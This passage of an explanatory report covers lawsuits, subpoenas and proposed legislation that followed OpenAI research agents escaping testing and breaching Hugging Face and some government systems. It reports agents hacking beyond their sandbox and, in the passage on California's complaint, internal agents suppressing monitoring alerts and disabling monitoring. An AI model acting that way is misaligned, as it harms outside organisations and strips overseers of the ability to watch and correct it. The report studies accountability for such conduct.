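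The legal basis for Bonta's demand and the exact records he sought are less clear than in Alabama's case. Bonta had said he was watching the AI industry's compliance with state laws, including those on consumer protection, data security and privacy. When he sued in November, he relied on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

### The nonprofit's lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29 under California's computer crime law, Penal Code section 502. The law prohibits knowingly accessing someone else's computer system, or causing someone to access it, without permission. LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking or using Hugging Face's data and introducing a "computer contaminant", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

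LASST wants an injunction rather than damages. The court order would bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing other organisations' systems without permission, Liu reported. The law already forbids this, but an injunction would also let the court hold OpenAI in contempt if it broke the order.

A California law in force since January 1, Civil Code section 1714.46, prevents developers and users of AI from arguing as a defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". This removes one of the difficulties with applying hacking laws to AI agents, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It argues that the company knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The best evidence for that would be the same staff messages that Hawley needs.

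LASST could lose before it gets that far. The agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST, and the section on autonomous AI applies to harm "to the plaintiff". OpenAI's lawyers will probably ask what harm LASST has suffered and whether it has the right to sue.

OpenAI told WIRED that the lawsuit was "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. No ruling in the case is known as of early December.

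### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued on November 16, less than seven weeks after serving his subpoena. He filed in the same court as LASST and named the same two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance, which under California law means interfering with rights that a community shares.

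In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He writes that the company "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Hawley's charge of recklessness depends on whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them, which Bonta does not specify.

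He also writes that OpenAI claims to have realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The August report is slightly more favourable to OpenAI, since the company's own alert on July 19 came before Hugging Face told it.

The count of 80 incidents is the most important new information. It comes from Bonta's complaint, where he makes his allegations "on information and belief", a standard phrase for claims that a plaintiff has grounds to believe but has not yet proved. The total doesn't show how serious the incidents were, and some may have been trivial, but OpenAI did not dispute it in its published reply. It is unknown whether OpenAI gave the figure in answer to the subpoena or volunteered it. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had "engaged" with Bonta's office to share information. Either way, OpenAI was able to produce a count for a state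 investigator, so it could now send one to Casar, even though it may not have had one ready for him in August.

Bonta also used OpenAI's newer disclosures. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month earlier, Casar had complained that OpenAI would neither confirm nor deny reports of disconnected monitoring. OpenAI has now admitted that the problem exists, though these may not be the same cases.

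Bonta does not seem to have got everything he wanted, even with a subpoena. He wrote that the true extent of OpenAI's violations was "unknown due to OpenAI's lack of transparency and misrepresentations", though he may have written this partly to leave room to add claims later. Reports of the complaint do not indicate whether OpenAI told his investigators who approved the July restart.

The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of its unfair competition law. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer the company had misled. Bonta is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost it much more.

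Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That's a reasonable complaint about Bonta's choice of target, but it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its testing.

On November 22, Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Executives reportedly told worried employees that tests had to move fast, which would support his claim if he has records of the exchange. No ruling has been reported since. Defendants in California usually have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer may not be due until mid-December or later.

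### What each demand could force out

| Demand | Can it compel OpenAI? | What the public might see | Known result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley letter | No | Whatever Hawley chose to release | No reply or documents reported |
| 15-state letter | No, but destroying evidence could bring penalties | Nothing directly | No public reply known |
| Alabama subpoena | Yes, if a court enforces it | Probably little unless Alabama sues | Compliance unclear |
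| California subpoena | Yes, if a court enforces it | Evidence the state uses in its lawsuit | A lawsuit followed; no released documents known |
| LASST lawsuit | Yes, if the case gets far enough | Court filings and evidence at trial | No ruling known |
| California lawsuit | Yes, if the case gets far enough | Court filings and evidence at trial | The alleged count of over 80 incidents; no ruling reported |

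The lawsuits are the most likely way to get public answers to Hawley's questions. If the court rejects OpenAI's early objections, the lawsuits move to discovery, when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Lawyers could then ask OpenAI's staff directly about June 27 and July 7. But discovery can take many months, judges often let companies keep sensitive material confidential, and OpenAI could settle before any of the evidence became public.

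Hawley could move faster if OpenAI cooperated. Alabama's deadline fell 17 days before his, and California's investigators had the count of incidents by mid-November. OpenAI could give his subcommittee copies of any records it has already collected for the states with little extra work, so the time needed to search for records is no longer much of a reason for delay.

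## The investigation after October 1: legislation, subpoena powers and the change of Senate control

The September 30 hearing is the last confirmed step in the subcommittee's investigation. In the nine weeks since, no outlet is known to have reported a follow-up letter, another hearing, a subpoena or a threat of one, staff interviews, a report or a formal end to the investigation. Some of that work, especially interviews, normally happens in private.

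On October 1, the day OpenAI's answers were due, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill to hold companies responsible for hacking by their AI agents. Hawley was also still pushing his 2025 bill with Blumenthal to have the Energy Department test advanced AI. Neither bill has become law.

Hawley will lose his chairmanship in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate after winning it in November. He could still issue a subpoena before then, but he almost certainly couldn't enforce one.

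### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The bill Hawley and Murphy announced would amend the federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to cover the people behind an AI agent. The fullest public summary of its terms comes from Taiwan, by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*:

- Operators, the people or companies running an agent, would face criminal and civil liability if they knew it would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
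- Developers would face the same liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both, including for conspiracy and attempted hacking.

Roll Call reported that Hawley spoke of "reckless" design when he described his plan on September 29. The developer test in this summary is easier to meet, because "reasonable" precautions and "should have known" are the language of negligence. Hawley may have lowered the standard, or he may have been using "reckless" loosely.

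The difference would matter a lot in a case like the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI both developed and operated the agents, and it could hardly deny knowing that they might hack, because it was testing their ability to do so. The argument would therefore be about its precautions. A prosecutor could start with what OpenAI has already published, including that the package store gave agents a way onto the internet and that OpenAI restarted the tests two days after finding the store compromised. To prove recklessness, the prosecutor would need much better evidence of what staff knew at the time.

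Prosecutors couldn't use the bill against anyone for the July breach itself, though, because the Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws.

The power the bill gives state attorneys general could be its most useful part. Alabama's attorney general had to investigate the breach under a consumer protection law that doesn't fit it very well. Under this bill, he could have used a hacking law written for AI agents.

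Murphy emphasised prison. His press release, which Targeted News Service carried, had a title about forcing developers to "Prioritize Safety or Face Prison Time". The prison penalty also looks like the part of the bill most open to attack. Federal crimes usually require proof that someone knew what they were doing, and many senators would hesitate to jail an executive for something the executive merely should have known. Fines and damages would be easier to defend under a "should have known" standard.

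The senators may not have formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that they had. But Hawley's own release, also on Targeted News Service, describes them as announcing it, and LaCasse reported only plans to introduce it. Hawley's office does use "introduce" when a bill has been introduced, as in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2025). No bill number, committee vote or floor vote has surfaced, so "announced" is the safer description.

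Hawley already had a broader bill, which dealt with civil liability rather than hacking. In September 2025 he and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that people harmed by them could bring product liability claims, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office.

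In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that goes further than Hawley and Murphy's proposal. It would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The White House prefers existing law

The Trump administration agrees with Hawley that AI creators should be liable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable". But Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

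Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of control. On October 9, after Anthropic made a disclosure about its own models, his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and fix any harm. The task force did not specify what would happen to a company that did not disclose an incident.

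It is also unclear what law the task force was relying on. At the September hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego complained that companies have no obligation to report rogue models, 葉 reported.

Several legal experts doubt that existing law is enough, partly because the federal hacking law requires proof of intent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it is unsettled whether AI companies have a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

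The problem Hayum raises is smaller in OpenAI's case because the company both built and ran the models. The problem Weil raises is harder to overcome, because OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face and a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone intended the attack.

Bessent has a decent argument on civil claims. Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor who testified on September 30, called the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, according to Roll Call. A company hurt by someone else's agents could probably sue for negligence today. But Ohm preferred new legislation to the confusing case law he expected without it.

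### The Energy Department testing bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. The bill is meant to identify dangerous systems before they cause damage, while liability applies afterward.

The bill would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy. Any developer whose systems cross a computing threshold would have to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill sets that threshold at 10^26 calculations during training.

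According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, developers would have to submit their systems for tests of weaponisation and loss of control before deployment. The bill's text sets the penalties for refusing, which MeriTalk called "steep", at no less than $1 million a day.

Descriptions differ on how much power this would give the department. Hawley's office described a duty to submit information, while Reason (2025) described "testing and approval before deployment", which sounds much more like a licence. The bill's text bars developers from deploying an advanced system unless they comply with the programme. This is slightly weaker than a licensing requirement, but it could work like one if the department were slow.

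The bill probably would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. Developers would have to participate before a model enters commercial use, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model OpenAI never meant to release. The Energy Department might have found warning signs in GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but it would have had no obvious reason to see the research model, which did most of the damage.

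The department would also have to run some risky tests itself. It would need stronger containment than OpenAI had, because a test for loss of control could otherwise cause the kind of incident the federal programme was set up to predict.

These are reasons to extend the bill to internal testing rather than to drop it. At the hearing, Hobbhahn proposed putting independent researchers inside companies throughout development, which would cover the gap better.

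In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). They argued that swarms of agents hacking into public websites had removed any lingering doubts about the danger. No vote has been reported in either chamber.

AI legislation faced political obstacles. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day, and said Congress should "not smother American innovation". Trump wrote that AI taking over the world was "a HOAX".

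Trump's post replies to the researchers who warned about extinction, and Hawley himself isn't sure they are right. It doesn't address the evidence he and Blumenthal relied on in September, which was about hacking that had already happened. Johnson's objection is stronger, because mandatory testing would cost money and could delay products. The cost would be hardest to justify if the government's tests were poor predictors of how models behave.

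*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) relayed a Semafor report that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a rival to Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. Semafor's sources considered it the only AI safety bill with a realistic chance of passing before the election. Thune's involvement was a bad sign for Hawley and Blumenthal because, as majority leader, he decides what comes to the Senate floor.

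### How the subcommittee could force OpenAI to hand over documents

Senate Standing Rule XXVI lets every standing committee and its subcommittees subpoena witnesses and records, so Hawley has not needed any of these bills to get documents from OpenAI.

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's long-standing Rule 7(E) lets subcommittees set their own subpoena procedures. A subcommittee chairman who authorises a subpoena must notify the full committee's chairman and ranking member, who in this Congress are Rand Paul of Kentucky and Gary Peters of Michigan, and then wait 48 hours, not counting weekends. Paul and Peters can waive the wait, but the rule does not let either of them veto the subpoena. Hawley could also avoid the wait by certifying in writing that the subpoena was urgent.

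The subcommittee's rules determine whether Andy Kim, its ranking member, would have to agree to a subpoena. Other subcommittees of the same committee have usually required the ranking member's approval, or a majority vote if that senator objects. Kim seems unlikely to object, given his concern that companies don't report incidents. Hawley might have more trouble getting votes from his Republican colleagues, who at the hearing showed less interest in OpenAI's conduct.

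OpenAI could object that a software company's breach has little to do with disaster management, Washington, D.C., or the census. A committee can demand information only on subjects within its authority and for a legitimate purpose, such as writing laws. Hawley's bills make it easier for him to defend asking what precautions OpenAI took, because they would punish companies for failing to take reasonable ones.

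Attacks on government systems would help too. According to 葉, Hawley cited recent attacks on the Commerce and Education departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) at the hearing. Nextgov/FCW had reported in September that OpenAI's agents accessed Census and SEC data and tried to hack the Education Department's website. A subcommittee responsible for the census has an obvious interest in access to Census data.

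If OpenAI refused to comply with a subpoena, the Senate could go to court. Section 288d of title 2 of the United States Code and section 1365 of title 28 set out the process:

1. The subcommittee rules on OpenAI's objections and decides whether the company is in default.
2. The full Homeland Security Committee votes, by majority, to send the Senate a resolution authorising a lawsuit. The subcommittee can't do this on its own. The committee must also report how the subcommittee issued the subpoena, how far OpenAI complied, what objections the company raised, and how a civil case compares with a criminal one.
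3. The Senate votes on the resolution. If it passes, the Senate Legal Counsel, the chamber's own lawyer, sues in the federal district court in Washington.
4. The judge decides whether the subpoena is valid and can order OpenAI to comply. If it still refuses, the judge can hold it in contempt of court and impose penalties until it gives in.

The best precedent comes from another subcommittee of the same committee, the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. In October 2015 it subpoenaed Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of Backpage, as part of an investigation into sex trafficking on the classified advertising site. The Senate voted 96–0 to enforce the subpoena in March 2016, and a judge ordered Ferrer to comply in August. The court order came about ten months after the subpoena, even though no senator voted against enforcement.

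The Senate could also seek a prosecution. Under sections 192 and 194 of title 2 of the US Code, it can certify a refusal to comply with a subpoena to the US attorney for the District of Columbia, whose duty is then to take the matter to a grand jury. The offence is a misdemeanour, punishable by one month to a year in prison. Section 192 sets a maximum fine of $1,000, but general sentencing law raises it to $100,000 for a person and $200,000 for an organisation.

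A fine of $200,000 would be too small to matter to OpenAI. The threat of prison might worry Altman, but only if the subpoena required something of him personally and he deliberately refused. Prosecutors have declined to pursue such cases despite the wording of the law, so in practice Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. A conviction would punish the refusal but wouldn't produce the documents, so a civil case is the better route if Hawley wants to know who approved the July restart.

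Legal privilege would protect OpenAI less reliably from a Senate subpoena than it does in an ordinary lawsuit. Congress has long maintained that it can decide for itself whether to accept a claim of attorney–client privilege. Committees often accept such claims, and a judge might require them to, but OpenAI couldn't assume that everything CrowdStrike told OpenAI's lawyers about the breach would stay private.

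### Penalties for a false answer

OpenAI can legally ignore Hawley's letter. It can't legally lie in reply to it.

Section 1001 of title 18, the federal false statements law, covers any investigation that a congressional committee or subcommittee conducts under its authority and the chamber's rules. It applies to written answers as well as testimony, whether or not they are given under oath. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement, or hides a material fact through a "trick, scheme, or device", can go to prison for up to five years.

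OpenAI could leave a question blank or refer Hawley to the August report without breaking this law. It would run a much greater risk if it told him that no employee had warned executives about poor monitoring, when two reportedly had.

Casar had less protection in August because he and his colleagues wrote to OpenAI as individual members of the House minority, without a committee investigation. The part of the law that deals with Congress therefore probably didn't apply to OpenAI's reply.

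Section 1505 of title 18 also makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct a congressional inquiry, with the same maximum of five years in prison. Destroying or altering records to keep them from the subcommittee could violate it. Perjury, or lying under oath, carries the same maximum, but that matters little for OpenAI so far because nobody from the company has testified.

These penalties make a misleading reply a much worse choice than one with little detail. They may also encourage OpenAI's lawyers to say as little as possible.

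### What changes in January 2027

The new Congress begins on January 3. A subpoena issued in early December could reach OpenAI within days, but the company would need time to search its records, and any fight over enforcement would fall to the next Senate. Hawley's realistic options are to issue a subpoena anyway and leave it for his successor, or to publish whatever OpenAI has already given him.

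Under Rule XXVI, committee records belong to the Senate, not to the chairman, and members of the committee have a right to see them. If OpenAI has sent the subcommittee a reply, Kim should already be able to read it, and the new chairman will inherit it.

The investigation has no legal deadline and doesn't need a vote to continue. A new chairman could renew Hawley's 16 questions by letter. But the Homeland Security Committee first has to choose its leaders and members and set up its subcommittees, and it could reorganize or abolish the subcommittee Hawley chairs. Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, did not run for re-election, so someone else will have to lead the full committee.

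Section 1365 allows a pending Senate lawsuit to continue into the next Congress if the Senate or the committee tells the court that it still wants the information. The Senate has not brought such a lawsuit against OpenAI.

S. 2938 and the AI LEAD Act expire with the current Congress and will have to be reintroduced in the next one. The same applies to the AI Agent Accountability Act if Hawley and Murphy have introduced it. Durbin is retiring, so Hawley will need a new Democratic partner on the AI LEAD Act. Blumenthal and Murphy will still be in the Senate. Any bill Congress passes would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

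A subpoena needs neither, so the election probably helps the investigation more than it helps the legislation.

Kim is a natural choice to take over from Hawley, but no public statement that he would continue the investigation has surfaced. His closest statement was at the hearing, where he said policymakers could not rely on voluntary commitments. That remark concerns future rules, and he could act on it without asking who let the June run continue.

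Blumenthal may be the more likely investigator. He has already sent OpenAI seven questions of his own, and he is the senior Democrat on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which he chaired in 2023 and 2024. The subcommittee's rules have long let its chairman issue subpoenas after notifying the ranking member, even without that senator's consent. If Blumenthal returned as chairman, he could subpoena the list of escapes and unauthorised actions he asked for in September, which would give OpenAI a legal reason to provide it. He has not announced plans to do so.

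Democrats also won the House. Before the election, they were preparing to set up a select committee on AI with subpoena power, with Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California leading the push, according to LaCasse. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries was reportedly open to it. Democrats on committees that already oversee AI might resist giving up some of their jurisdiction.

A House committee would have to enforce its subpoenas differently, because section 1365 covers only the Senate. But it could take up Casar's unanswered questions, and OpenAI could no longer count on the majority to ignore them.
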